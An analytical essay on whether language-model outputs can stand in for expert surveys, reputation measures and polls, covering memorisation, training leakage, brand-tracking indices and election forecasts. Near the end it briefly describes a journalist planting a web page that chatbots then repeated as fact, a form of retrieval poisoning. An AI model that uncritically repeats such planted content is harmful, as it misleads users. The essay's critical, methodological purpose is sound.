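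GPT-4o was right 49% of the time, so it was not simply repeating the old scores. It was right on 36% of the 877 cases that had changed, and every other model also did worse on those. The drop could come from partial memory or from the difficulty of judging a country in the middle of a change. Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, found the same weakness when models scored the power of civil society decade by decade. For France, the rank correlation with V-Dem was 0.87 for the level but 0.40 for the change from one decade to the next, which is the measure a researcher needs to tell whether democracy is declining.

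Denney and DiGiuseppe ran another test on the party scales to check whether JEV had memorised the expert placements. If it had, it should do better on parties in the expert survey than on parties outside it. They compared JEV's scale with scores derived from manifestos, which exist for both groups. The correlation was 0.62 for parties in the survey and 0.47 for the rest, which is consistent with memorisation. But most of the parties outside the survey came from countries that the survey did not cover that year, and JEV may have less information about those countries.

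Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence against pure recall. They also had ChatGPT compare senators on support for gun control, which had no established scale. The resulting scores predicted how senators voted on a gun law in 2022, after the model's training data ended.

### When nobody can ask the experts any more

In 2025, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency began mass layoffs across the US federal government. Researchers wanted to know whether it was targeting agencies that people saw as liberal. They could no longer rely on asking experts, because knowing which agencies had lost staff may have changed how the experts saw those agencies. The most recent suitable survey, of more than 1,500 federal executives, dated from 2014.

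Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, argues that a model trained before the layoffs preserves what people had written about the agencies up to then. Wu took three open-weight models released before the layoffs began and asked each one, three times for every pair of 123 agencies, which agency people perceive as more liberal. The resulting scores correlated with the 2014 survey at 0.80 to 0.90. With budget and staff numbers held constant, agencies with more liberal scores were more likely to have layoffs, as an earlier analysis using the survey had also found.

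Wu then built a scale of how far people see an agency as producing, spreading or supporting knowledge, which no survey had measured. The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health scored highest. Agencies with higher scores were more likely to have layoffs, even when Wu held ideology constant.

Wu doesn't recommend chatbots as a general replacement for experts and proposes two conditions for using them. First, researchers need strong theory or real-world evidence that the construct should matter for the outcome. Second, researchers must be unable to survey experts now, but a survey must have been possible before the event. If a survey was impossible even then, the training data probably contain too little information.

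The two conditions rule out a lot of careless use, but a construct can meet both while the model's scores for it are wrong. The ideology scores can at least be checked against the 2014 survey, though ideology is also where researchers needed the model least. Wu concedes that the knowledge scale has no such benchmark and warns that someone who keeps refining a prompt could end up with a meaningless scale that happens to predict the outcome.

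### Predicting what a study found

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, compared ChatGPT with research findings instead of expert opinions. They took 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in nine marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. Its answers matched the published result 76.5% of the time in 2024, with GPT-3.5, and 80% in 2025, with GPT-5 mini.

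A coin toss would get 50%, so Cicek and colleagues adjust the 80% for guessing:

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.60.$$

Even this is too generous, because a coin toss is the wrong comparison when most of the hypotheses are true. ChatGPT was right about only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had not supported. If $s$ is the share of hypotheses that the research supported and $a$ is ChatGPT's accuracy on those, then

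$$0.80 = s\,a + (1-s) \times 0.164.$$

Since $a$ cannot be more than 1, $s$ must be at least 0.76. A program that answered "true" every time would therefore have scored at least 76%. If the research supported 80% of the hypotheses, the comparison would look like this:

| | ChatGPT | Always "true" | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported hypotheses, correct | 96% | 100% | 50% |
| Unsupported hypotheses, correct | 16% | 0% | 50% |
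| All hypotheses, correct | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Average of the first two rows | 56% | 50% | 50% |

On these assumptions, Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for how often each answer occurs, is 0.16 instead of 0.60. Kappa cannot exceed about 0.23, whatever the true share. ChatGPT mostly said yes and could barely tell the hypotheses that held up from those that didn't.

ChatGPT gave the same answer all ten times for about 87% of the hypotheses. It was right every time on 73% and wrong every time on 13.9%, and its answers varied for the remaining 13%. Washington State University's press release, *AI gets a D*, cites the 73% as evidence of inconsistency, but that figure leaves out the hypotheses ChatGPT consistently got wrong.

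The study is a limited test of expertise. As Cicek and colleagues point out, an unsupported hypothesis may still be true. They tested GPT-5 mini, a small, free model that OpenAI has since surpassed several times, and had no panel of marketing professors for comparison. Professors might find these hypotheses hard to judge too. The articles were free to read online, so ChatGPT could have been recalling them, but its poor score on the unsupported hypotheses suggests that it was not.

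### When several models agree

Agreement between models from different companies can make their scores look closer to experts' scores than they are. Corti and Siraj treat agreement between their three models as a sign that a score is reliable. For parties' positions on environmental protection, the standard deviation between the models' scores averaged only 0.29 points, but the models' average was 0.82 points away from the experts'. All three models placed parties too far towards the green end, Claude by 0.48 points and GPT-4o and Gemini by 0.87.

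Disagreement between the models only weakly predicted distance from the experts, with rank correlations of 0.36 for environmental protection and 0.43 for climate change. Some of the disagreement came from how many sentences each model treated as relevant, not from the parties' positions. GPT-4o counted only 4% of sentences, compared with 23% for Claude and 25% for Gemini.

The federal agency scores show how much of the models' error can be shared. Two of Wu's models, Mistral Small 3 and Phi-4, had correlations of 0.80 and 0.82 with the 2014 survey. If each model had reproduced the survey's ratings plus its own independent error, their correlation with each other would have been about

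$$0.80 \times 0.82 = 0.66.$$

It was 0.92. The two models departed from the survey in largely the same way, although different companies had trained them. That might be because both learned from similar text with the same slant, because the survey was noisy, or because perceptions of the agencies had changed since 2014 and both models had picked that up. The agreement between the models cannot show which explanation is right.

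Agreement between a model and individual experts can also mislead. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 and human experts compared the same ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The model agreed with 68% of the individual human judgements, while two experts judging the same pair agreed only 58% of the time. A judge that always sides with the majority will agree with individual experts more often than they agree with each other, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model is the better judge. If experts split 70 to 30 on every pair, two of them agree with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, while a judge that sides with the majority agrees with 70% of them. With only ten pairs, the 68% is also very uncertain.

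Models can still help find the cases on which experts are likely to disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that experts agreed with one another on 93% of the texts that different models labelled alike, and on 60% of those where the models disagreed. A team could label its texts with a few models and reserve the experts' time for those on which the models disagree.

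The method works less well when most of the models fall on the same side of a real dispute. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules did not say how to judge a candidate's reasoning, the examiners split two to one between two defensible readings. Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the majority's range and only one came close to the third examiner's, so the models' marks alone would have made the question look almost settled.

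## Can a chatbot measure the reputation of a company or a place?

ChatGPT's ranking of American senators matched political activists' views of them better than voting records did, which suggests that language models pick up reputations from what people write. Marketers and journalists have applied the same idea to companies and cities, and some treat a chatbot's answers as a sign of public opinion. Fairly good evidence shows that such answers can measure what chatbots tell their users, but there is much less evidence that they measure what the public thinks.

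### What surveys ask and what chatbot indices count

A company's reputation is what people who know it think of it, and researchers ordinarily measure it by asking them. *The Language Blind Spot* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that they use surveys such as RepTrak, which cover several countries and several groups with a stake in the company. Respondents can say they have never heard of a company, and researchers can exclude those answers so that obscurity doesn't count as disapproval. Surveys can also separate fame from regard. For instance, in its BrandZ data, the research firm Kantar scores how readily a brand comes to mind separately from how meaningful and how different people find it.

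A chatbot-based index instead counts mentions, positions in lists, favourable words or wins over a rival in the chatbot's answers. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, define the first two exactly. Brand recommendation probability is the share of repeated answers in which the brand appears. Mean reciprocal rank also takes account of its position:

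$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{r_j},$$

where $r_j$ is the brand's position in answer $j$, and an answer without the brand adds zero. A brand that always comes third has a recommendation probability of 100% and an MRR of 0.33. A brand that comes first in a third of the answers and is missing from the rest has a probability of 33% and the same MRR. An analyst who sees only the MRR can't tell them apart.

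Malthouse and colleagues compile their list of competitors mainly from outside sources. An analyst who takes the list from the chatbot's answers will never notice if a well-known brand is missing from all the answers.

Even counting names is error-prone. For Żatuchin (2026), in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, a program searched answers for the brand names in a dictionary. In a check of 50 answers about gifts, 9 of its 52 hits were ordinary words such as "beats" and "block", and it found at most 43% of the brands. (An AI agent, not a person, compiled the correct list.)

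Chatbots also differ in how many brands they mention, and the difference depends on the subject. When GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash answered questions about gifts, one averaged 8.41 brands per answer and the other 0.94. On questions about which brand leads a category, the chatbot that had named more gift brands averaged 3.01 and the other 3.91. A length limit cut off most of Gemini's answers to the category questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a company's share of answers can rise just because the analyst has added a chatbot that writes longer lists.

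### Why the lists change while the shares hold steady

In January 2026, SparkToro, which sells data about what audiences read and search for, published a test of whether a company can track its standing in chatbots. It ran the test with Gumshoe, a start-up that sells such tracking. About 600 volunteers ran 12 fixed prompts, on subjects such as chef's knives and cancer hospitals, a total of 2,961 times on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that the chance of getting the same list again from ChatGPT or Google was under 1 in 100, and under 1 in 1,000 for the same list in the same order. In SparkToro's *Office Hours* (2026), a webinar about the study, co-founder Rand Fishkin says that someone would have to ask Google's AI about 124 times to see a list repeated, and 1,429 times to see it repeated in the same order.

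The share of answers that included a given brand was much steadier. The City of Hope hospital appeared in 69 of ChatGPT's 71 answers about cancer care, but came first in only about a third of them. On average across the prompts, the three most frequent brands appeared in 64% of ChatGPT's answers, 68% of Google's and 73% of Claude's. Gumshoe got similar shares when it repeated the questions at different times.

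A list can be unstable even when nothing about the chatbot changes. Suppose that a chatbot decides independently whether to include each of nine brands, three of them with a probability of 70% and six with a probability of 30%. Two answers agree about a 70% brand if both include it or both leave it out, which has a probability of $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. The figure is the same for a 30% brand. Two lists match only if the answers agree about all nine:

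$$0.58^9 \approx 0.007,$$

or about 1 in 135. If the names also come in random order, the chance of an exact repeat is about 1 in 800. Both numbers are close to SparkToro's, yet the underlying probabilities never moved. Over 100 answers, the measured share for a 70% brand would typically be within 5 points of 70%.

The ranking of brands can change between samples even when their shares are steady. If one brand's true share is 70% and another's is 67%, a sample of 100 answers will put them in the wrong order about a third of the time.

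A brand's average position stabilizes over many answers, so Fishkin goes too far in calling the order within an answer random and advising marketers to ignore it. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, compared the first brand a model gave for a category with its longer lists of recommendations. When that brand appeared in a list, it came first 60% of the time. The lists had a median of four brands, so in random order that brand would have come first about a quarter of the time.

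Both partners in the SparkToro study had commercial interests. Gumshoe's product reports shares, so the results favour it over trackers that report ranks. SparkToro doesn't sell a tracker, but on the evening before the webinar it launched a feature that suggests prompts its customers' audiences are likely to use. Fishkin is also a friend of one of Gumshoe's founders, though he says he started out suspecting that the whole business was a scam. Anyone can check the result about lists by asking a chatbot the same question ten times, but the result about shares depends more on Gumshoe, which ran the most important follow-up test.

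Real users word their prompts differently, so one test had about 140 volunteers write their own request for headphones as a gift for a relative who travels. Hardly any two requests were alike. Gumshoe ran 142 of these prompts through seven models, and the brands' shares looked almost the same as when one prompt was repeated many times. But Parikh cites an audit by Jack and colleagues in which paraphrases of one request produced few recommendations in common. Whether shares stay stable when the prompt is reworded probably depends on the subject. In SparkToro's second test, on brand design agencies, a field with very many firms, the shares were much lower.

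Gumshoe's guidance gives a margin of error of 5 points for 490 answers and 1 point for 9,800. These are roughly the margins for independent random draws, so they leave out error from the choice of questions and models. MediaPost notes that the researchers also didn't collect data on how the chatbots described each brand, so the study doesn't show whether the descriptions were favorable.

### Naming a brand and recommending one

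Parikh asked 102 models about brands in 42 product and service categories, using four versions of the prompt. These asked the model to name a brand, choose one, recommend one, or give recommendations and then say which it would pick.

| Request | Categories where the models' most common answer differed from "name" | Answers matching the brand that the same model usually named |
|---|---|---|
| Name | – | 89% |
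| Choose | 6 of 42 | 73% |
| Recommend | 16 of 42 | 57% |
| Recommend, then pick one | 26 of 42 | 31% |

The models answered Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand and Brooks when asked to pick one. The same change of verb moved their answers from Chrome to Firefox, from WhatsApp to Signal and from Delta to Singapore Airlines. The named brands were market leaders, and the picked ones were mostly smaller brands with a specialist following. "Name" seems to measure fame, and "pick" something closer to preference. A company can therefore dominate the answers or be absent from them, depending on which verb the question uses.

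The preference may not reflect public opinion. Parikh traced it through three families of open models whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. The largest shift came in preference optimisation, a stage of post-training in which a model learns from pairs of answers which is better. This stage raised the probability of the picked brand over the named one by 24, 11 and 16 points. But the training pairs contained almost no brands. In one set of 260,000 pairs, the better answer to a request for advice put the brand in question first only 3 times. The same stage moved one model's choice of sauce from ketchup to pesto.

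Parikh suspects that the other AI models used to judge which answers were better caused the shift, but hasn't shown it. All three model families come from one laboratory, and for one of them a different measure puts the shift at a later stage. If the finding holds, a company's score could jump after a model update even though neither the company nor its customers had changed. An index of AI companies has another problem, because Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, while other companies' models did so in 15%.

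### The language of the question

Most companies use English to check their standing in chatbots. For *The Language Blind Spot*, Żatuchin asked three chatbots with web search 15 questions about each of 66 brands, in twelve languages, and collected 35,640 answers. The brands came from eleven northern and central European countries and ranged from Volkswagen and IKEA to Lietuvos paštas, the Lithuanian postal service. Some questions asked for the leading companies in an industry and country.

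Asking in a company's home language instead of English raised the share of answers that included it by 80 percentage points for local companies and 15 points for multinationals. The tone changed much less, becoming more positive by 6 points out of 100 for local companies and 10 for multinationals. An English-language index would therefore rank local companies far too low to reflect what their own customers see.

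Tone also varied between languages, averaging +0.14 in Estonian and −0.15 in English on a scale from −1 to +1. Part of this gap may come from the scoring program, which, Żatuchin warns, rates long, list-like answers as more negative than a person would. The median answer was 289 words long in English and 189 in Finnish.

Repeating the questions would not have revealed the problem. In a smaller test on 20 brands, repeated answers in the same language had an average similarity between 0.925 and 0.941 out of 1, so an English-only index could look reliable. An analyst has to decide whose questions the index represents. If a chatbot names a Lithuanian company in 10% of English answers and 90% of Lithuanian ones, the company's score is 10 for foreign investors who ask in English and 82 for an audience that asks in Lithuanian nine times out of ten.

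Żatuchin's affiliation with Rankfor.AI matters here too, because the result gives companies a reason to buy more of what Rankfor.AI sells. But the share of answers is a simple count, and Żatuchin has published the raw data. The study includes no human survey for comparison, and Żatuchin says it measures the models' output, not how people regard the brands.

### Ranking countries and cities

The largest study of places tried to measure bias rather than reputation. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) sent GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions between March and May 2025. They compared 197 countries, and states, cities and neighbourhoods within some of them, on 311 qualities, which ranged from safety and business climate to better bread and smarter or "smellier" people.

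When Kerche and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the best country in the world, it gave a long reply with several criteria and no winner. So they asked about two places at a time ("Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?") and instructed the model to answer with one name. They had to ask about every pair because the model's choices weren't transitive. It could choose A over B and B over C, but C over A. With each pair asked in both orders, 197 countries required 197 × 196 = 38,612 questions for each quality.

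A place gained a point if the model chose it in both orders and lost a point if the model chose the other place both times. If the answers differed, both got zero. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has one win and one loss, so its total is zero, the same as if the model had no preference. The Bradley–Terry model, which Wu and colleagues used for senators, has the same weakness because it places everyone on a single scale.

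ChatGPT ranked Western Europe high on many qualities and much of Africa low. It put France first for artsy people and for bread, and Chad last for smart people. University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) explains that richer, well-documented places repeatedly rank well. Kerche and colleagues name five overlapping biases, a list they present as their own interpretation. Some places have more text about them (availability). The model also repeats common word pairings (pattern) and stereotypes (trope), flattens varied opinions into one (averaging), and uses things that are easy to count, such as Michelin stars, in place of things that aren't (proxy).

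A chatbot differs most from a survey when it is asked about places that little has been written about. The lowest-ranked countries for artistic people and bread were small, such as Brunei and the Marshall Islands. A survey respondent who knows nothing about bread in the Marshall Islands can say so, but the prompt required the model to pick one country, so a lack of information showed up as a bad reputation. Forced choice also hides how strong a preference is, because a slight preference and an overwhelming one both count as a win. Ties and refusals made up about 16% of comparisons between countries and were most common for insulting questions.

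The model gave the same answer to a repeated question 97% of the time. Kerche and colleagues don't treat their rankings as correct or incorrect, but the press coverage was less careful. Axios' *What ChatGPT thinks about San Francisco* (2026) reported that ChatGPT "perceives" the city to have a weaker sense of community and fewer attractive residents, although the researchers had not asked any residents or visitors.

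### Chatbots compared with consumers

Few researchers have directly compared chatbots' answers about brands with consumers' views. The best-known comparison, *Determining the Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Perceptual Analysis* (Li, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), tested whether language models could reproduce a perceptual map, a chart that places brands close together if consumers see them as similar. For 21 car brands, a model completed sentences such as "The car brand BMW is similar to the car brand" thousands of times. Hundreds of people completed the same sentences or rated pairs of brands. Because a famous brand such as Ford turns up after almost any prompt, the researchers compared patterns of answers instead of raw counts.

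They then took brands in threes and checked whether the model and the people agreed on, for instance, whether Audi is more like BMW than like Ford. INFORMS's *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Participants in Some Future Market Research?* (2024), the publisher's press release, gives the agreement as 75% to 85%. A coin toss would agree half the time, however, and the researchers also adjusted the figures for noise in the data. In one comparison, raw agreement was 71.9% and the most that the noise allowed was about 93%, which gives

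$$\frac{71.9}{93.0} \approx 77\%.$$

A coin toss scores 54% on this scale, so the model scored about halfway between chance and the best possible result. Similarity ratings from the stronger GPT-4 scored 87%, nearly three quarters of the way.

This worked well for cars. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) reports better agreement for them than for clothing and hotels. But the map shows which brands resemble each other, not which ones people admire. BMW and Mercedes would appear close together whether the public liked or disliked both.

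Malthouse and colleagues come closer to testing whether chatbots can measure reputation. They had six models recommend cordless drills, boat cruises, cat food, coffee makers and hiking jackets, and compared the results with data on the brands' popularity, advertising, press coverage, search interest and online discussion. The models often left out established brands. Prominence in the answers was associated mainly with search interest and online discussion, with little evidence of a link to popularity. Search interest and online discussion are signs of attention, which a company can also get from bad publicity.

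The models had information about some of the brands missing from their answers, since these brands appeared once the prompt mentioned their distinctive selling points. Describing the customer's needs also changed the recommendations. The models answered without web search, so a product that searches might do better or worse. In Parikh's spot check, though, Claude Opus 5.5 had access to web search but didn't use it for any of the 42 categories.

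### Chatbot answers as a construct of their own

People who sell and study these indices have a good reply to most of this, which is that customers now ask chatbots what to buy, so what a chatbot says about a company matters whether or not the public agrees. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found that 51% of the people it surveyed use AI to search the web, and that 47% of those users, or about a quarter of everyone surveyed, trust the answers to a great or reasonable extent. Malthouse and colleagues add that a customer may never consider a brand that the chatbot leaves out. A hospital that appears in 69 of 71 answers has an advantage over one that appears in none, even if doctors think the second is better.

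The argument justifies an index of chatbot output, since the chatbot is the right thing to question for that purpose. The questions must therefore resemble those that customers ask, in the same languages and through the same products. Fishkin says that tracking tools often ask for the top five of something, whereas real users hardly ever give a number. According to Search Engine Land, SparkToro left two other questions open, namely how many prompts represent a market and whether the APIs that trackers rely on behave like the consumer products.

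An index of what the public reads might also need to give Google's AI more weight than ChatGPT. According to SparkToro, AI tools account for 2.9% of desktop web visits and search engines for 34%, and 18% of Google's results pages now include an AI-written overview. The country rankings fall short even as a measure of what the public reads, because a user who asked ChatGPT for the best country got a hedged essay instead of a ranking.

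None of this makes an index of chatbot answers a measure of public regard. If chatbots shape opinion, an index might predict changes in a company's reputation. To show that, researchers would have to survey people about the same companies several times and find that changes in the answers come before changes in opinion. The studies described here didn't do this. Opinion could also shape the answers, if chatbots repeat what people have already written, or news coverage could shape both. Companies also have an incentive to plant content that changes the answers without changing public opinion.

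A company can measure both its reputation and its visibility in chatbots' answers. Suppose that 80% of the customers who know a company trust it, but it appears in only 5% of chatbots' answers. The company probably has a visibility problem with chatbots, not a bad reputation. If it used the 5% to measure its reputation, it might try to fix a product that its customers like.

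## Has the model already seen the answer?

A survey is a fair test of a chatbot-based index only if the survey's results could not have influenced the chatbot. The chatbot's answers are contaminated if they were influenced by earlier measurements of the construct or by people trying to change the measurement. Old polls can reach a chatbot through its training text or a web search. Companies and campaigns can publish pages designed to change its answers, and a developer's post-training can push its answers on a particular subject in one direction. Chatbots can also change the opinions that a survey later measures.

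### Results in the training text

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for American economic statistics, giving it only the name of each statistic and a date. The model's unemployment rates were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for dates before its training data ended in October 2023, and by 0.26 for later dates. Its figures for the monthly change in jobs had almost no error for the ten years before the cutoff and an average error of 97% afterwards. No forecaster is that accurate, so the model must have memorised the numbers. Presidential approval ratings, which news outlets report constantly, are probably just as easy to memorise.

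This is why a match with published results can't show how skilled a model is. To find out whether a model could have predicted a 2015 survey, a researcher would need a copy trained only on text from before the survey, but has only the full model, which was also trained on later text. If the full model gets the survey right, it might be repeating the published result, or the copy might have got it right too. A wrong answer doesn't show that the copy would have failed, since the full model might be repeating what people mistakenly expected at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that no set of prompts to the full model can establish what the copy would have answered.

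Telling the model to disregard part of its training data doesn't help. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in each quarter was above 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010, 98.0% for quarters between 2010 and its real training cutoff, and 40% for quarters after that cutoff. The data cover only about five quarters after the cutoff, so 40% probably means two out of five, but that is still far below the earlier accuracy.

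Hiding names doesn't reliably work either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from transcripts of company earnings calls, and GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It also identified a call by the much smaller furniture maker Ethan Allen, along with its quarter and year. Replacing Trump's name with "the president" in a poll question would disguise much less than this.

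A model's memory can affect even text coding, where the evidence is in the prompt. The researchers suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened later. A list of the people an article names wouldn't change. A judgment about the tone of a 2007 article on house prices could, because an optimistic article looks ominous to anyone who knows about the 2008 crash. When Sarkar and Vafa had a model read earnings calls from the autumn of 2019 and list the risks the companies faced, it mentioned Covid-19 in more than a quarter of cases.

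### The no-leakage condition

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, work out when a test of a model's predictions is fair. They call the condition "no training leakage". Applied to survey questions, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_r D_r\left(\frac{P(t_r \mid D_r = 1)}{P(t_r)} - 1\right)\ell_r\right] = 0.$$

Here $D_r$ is 1 if the researcher included question $r$ in the test, $t_r$ records whether the question and its result were in the training data, and $\ell_r$ is the model's error on it. The fraction compares the probability of that training status among questions the researcher chose with its probability among questions in general. If the chosen questions are more likely than others to have been in the training data, and the model makes smaller errors on questions it was trained on, the sum is not zero and the test overstates the model's accuracy.

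Researchers need human answers to validate a silicon sample, and the easiest ones to get are in published polls, which the model has probably read. A validation study that uses these polls will report a smaller error than clients get when they ask new questions.

One way to detect leakage is to give the model the first half of a document and see whether it can complete the rest word for word. Ludwig and colleagues did this with 10,000 descriptions of bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016. GPT-4o completed 344 exactly, and 330 when told to disregard anything after the bill's introduction. With 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, the same kind of instruction raised exact completions from 60 to 73. An exact completion is strong evidence that the model memorised the text, but a model that fails the test may still have learned the result without memorising the sentence that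 reported it.

GPT-4o also correctly predicted whether the House would pass a bill for 91.2% of bills. Only 7.4% of the bills passed, though, so always predicting failure would have been correct for 92.6%.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests statistically whether a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on memorised information. Preventing leakage is safer than detecting it. A researcher can use an open-weight model and ask only about results that appeared after the developer released the weights, or compare the model with an unpublished survey. A random sample of Pew's published questions also meets the condition, but it shows only how well a model reproduces the results of Pew's published questions.

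Closed models are harder to test because companies don't disclose the training data, and researchers have questioned some of the cutoff dates companies state. Testing can also cause leakage if a company trains later models on the questions researchers send it. Ludwig and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI may have received 263 benchmark tests in this way.

### Elections that had not happened yet

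No model can have read the result of a future election. Verasight relied on this when it compared synthetic respondents with polls in 14 competitive US Senate races in November 2026. It started from a table of 21 million combinations of traits and places, which shows how many people fit each one, and adjusted it to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. From this table it drew 1,000 personas per state, and GPT-6 Sol estimated the probability that each would vote for each candidate. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before Election Day and compared them with polling averages from the same date:

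| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the winning margin (root-mean-square error) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count for more. Its square equals the square of the average lean plus the variance of the errors around that lean. Removing the lean leaves

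$$\sqrt{8.3^2 - 5.7^2} \approx 6.0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{6.4^2 - 3.8^2} \approx 5.1.$$

The synthetic forecasts would therefore still have been about a point worse after correcting for each method's lean, which nobody could have known in advance.

The polls were a fairly low standard that year. They had Democrats about 9 points ahead in the national House vote, but the party was on course to win it by about 14 (Morris, 2026). Some polls taken closer to the election were much more accurate. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) calculates the average error of five pollsters' final surveys in the six closest Senate races. The averages ranged from 2.1 points for the *New York Times* and Siena to 7.2 for Emerson.

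A difference of one winner in 14 races means little, especially since all the races moved with the same national swing. Verasight also used preliminary returns. But it tested a current model on a subject it calls arguably the best case for synthetic samples. The study's design ensures that GPT-6 Sol could not have memorized the results, although the model may still have learned from early polls of the same races.

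Verasight compared groups of voters among the synthetic respondents with the same groups in the CNN Voter Poll. The differences between groups were mostly in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.79, but they were too small. The largest errors were for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. The system that Morris and colleagues tested in June, which the Senate forecasts extend, also pulled groups towards an even split. Pew's digital twins, however, exaggerated the differences.

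Another forecast for the same elections missed in the opposite direction. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) gave personas biographies, memories of important events and, in some cases, recent news. The personas favoured Democrats for the House by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Those shown news leaned further towards Democrats, though with a lot of uncertainty. The researchers saw the gap between the personas and the polls as a sign of leftward bias. But the actual margin was about 14 points, so the personas were about 5 points too Democratic and the polls about 5 points too Republican. A model that copied the polls would have matched them perfectly and been about as wrong as the personas.

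James Ransom and Richard Whittle simulated the June 2026 by-election in Makerfield, Britain. According to the University of Salford's *Most AI models predicted a Reform win in Makerfield*, most of their models picked the Reform candidate, but Labour won easily. GPT-5.4-mini came close to the result, though the researchers point out that nobody had a principled way of choosing it before the count. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) uses the same kind of test in economics, evaluating models' estimates of official statistics before the figures come out.

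### A match that memory may not explain

*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) is better evidence of skill. It used a 2021–2022 survey that asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and what share of others in their country would. Worldwide, 69% were willing, but people guessed that only 43% were. The study asked four models to estimate the average guess in each country.

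Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by about 5 points on average, and its estimates of the perception gap (actual willingness minus the average guess) had a correlation of 0.77 with the real gaps. The correlation was 0.67 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.60 for GPT-4o mini and 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o mini missed the average guess by 13 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed it by 15.

The prompt used to get these results gave each country's actual willingness, so the models only had to estimate how far people underestimated it. Both the real and the estimated gap are calculated from that number, which may explain some of the correlation. A simple regression that used the same information and was fitted to other countries was as accurate as Claude. When Claude was given only the country's name, its error was 7.6 points.

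Powdthavee and Geiger told the models not to rely on memorised statistics, but this probably made little difference, judging by the evidence from GPT-4o. Two other controls are more informative, and they suggest that the models were reasoning from the data in the prompt rather than recalling results. If a model is recalling results, its answers should follow the country's name, but attaching the wrong country's name to the data changed the average error by less than a point. Leaving out willingness raised the error by 1.5 points for Claude and 2.2 for Llama, as expected if the models were using the data.

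A third control doesn't fit that as well. The researchers replaced the true willingness figures with false ones, giving 15% where most people were willing and 75% where most were not. Claude's error rose by only 0.8 points, which could be chance. A model that reasoned from the false figures should have made much larger errors. The errors of GPT-4o mini and Gemini rose by 5.3 and 3.8 points, so this control is most reassuring for the models that were least accurate to begin with.

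The survey results came out in early 2024, before the training data of the two best models, Claude and Llama, ended, so they could have been in that data. But Gemini, whose training data ended latest, did worst, and the results for individual countries appeared only in a chart and on an interactive website, so they are unlikely to be in much training text. Powdthavee and Geiger think reasoning is a better explanation than recall but acknowledge that they can't rule out recall.

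A model might also have learned only the study's main finding, that people underestimate others by about 26 points, and subtracted 26 from the willingness figure in the prompt. The published confidence interval implies that the gap has a standard deviation of almost 9 points across countries, so this shortcut would miss by about 7 points on average. That error is larger than Claude's but about half that of GPT-4o mini or Gemini. Swapping the countries' names wouldn't expose the shortcut, because it depends only on the willingness figure.

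### Polls that the chatbot looks up

A chatbot with web search can look up a poll it hasn't memorised. *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms* (Wheeler, 2026), a piece in a partisan American newsletter, describes a test from two weeks before the 2026 midterms. Wheeler told ten chatbots to read the polls, the betting markets and Wheeler's own election model before predicting the result. All ten predicted Democrats would win both the House and the Senate. Without that material, six predicted Republicans would keep the Senate. Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44.

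The polls clearly improved the predictions. But the ten chatbots drew on mostly the same few websites, so their unanimous answer was closer to one independent forecast than to ten.

An analyst can test for this by running the same prompts with web search on and off. If the index moves towards the latest poll when search is on, it is partly repeating that poll. Saving the pages each answer cites also helps show where a number came from. Blocking pollsters' websites is only a partial solution, because news articles quote their results.

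### Pages written to change the answer

People who know that chatbots read the web can write pages for them to find. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a BBC reporter describes publishing an article on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs, citing a contest in South Dakota. The article ranked the reporter first and included some journalists who did not exist. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. Hardly anyone else had written about the subject, so one page was enough for the whole answer.

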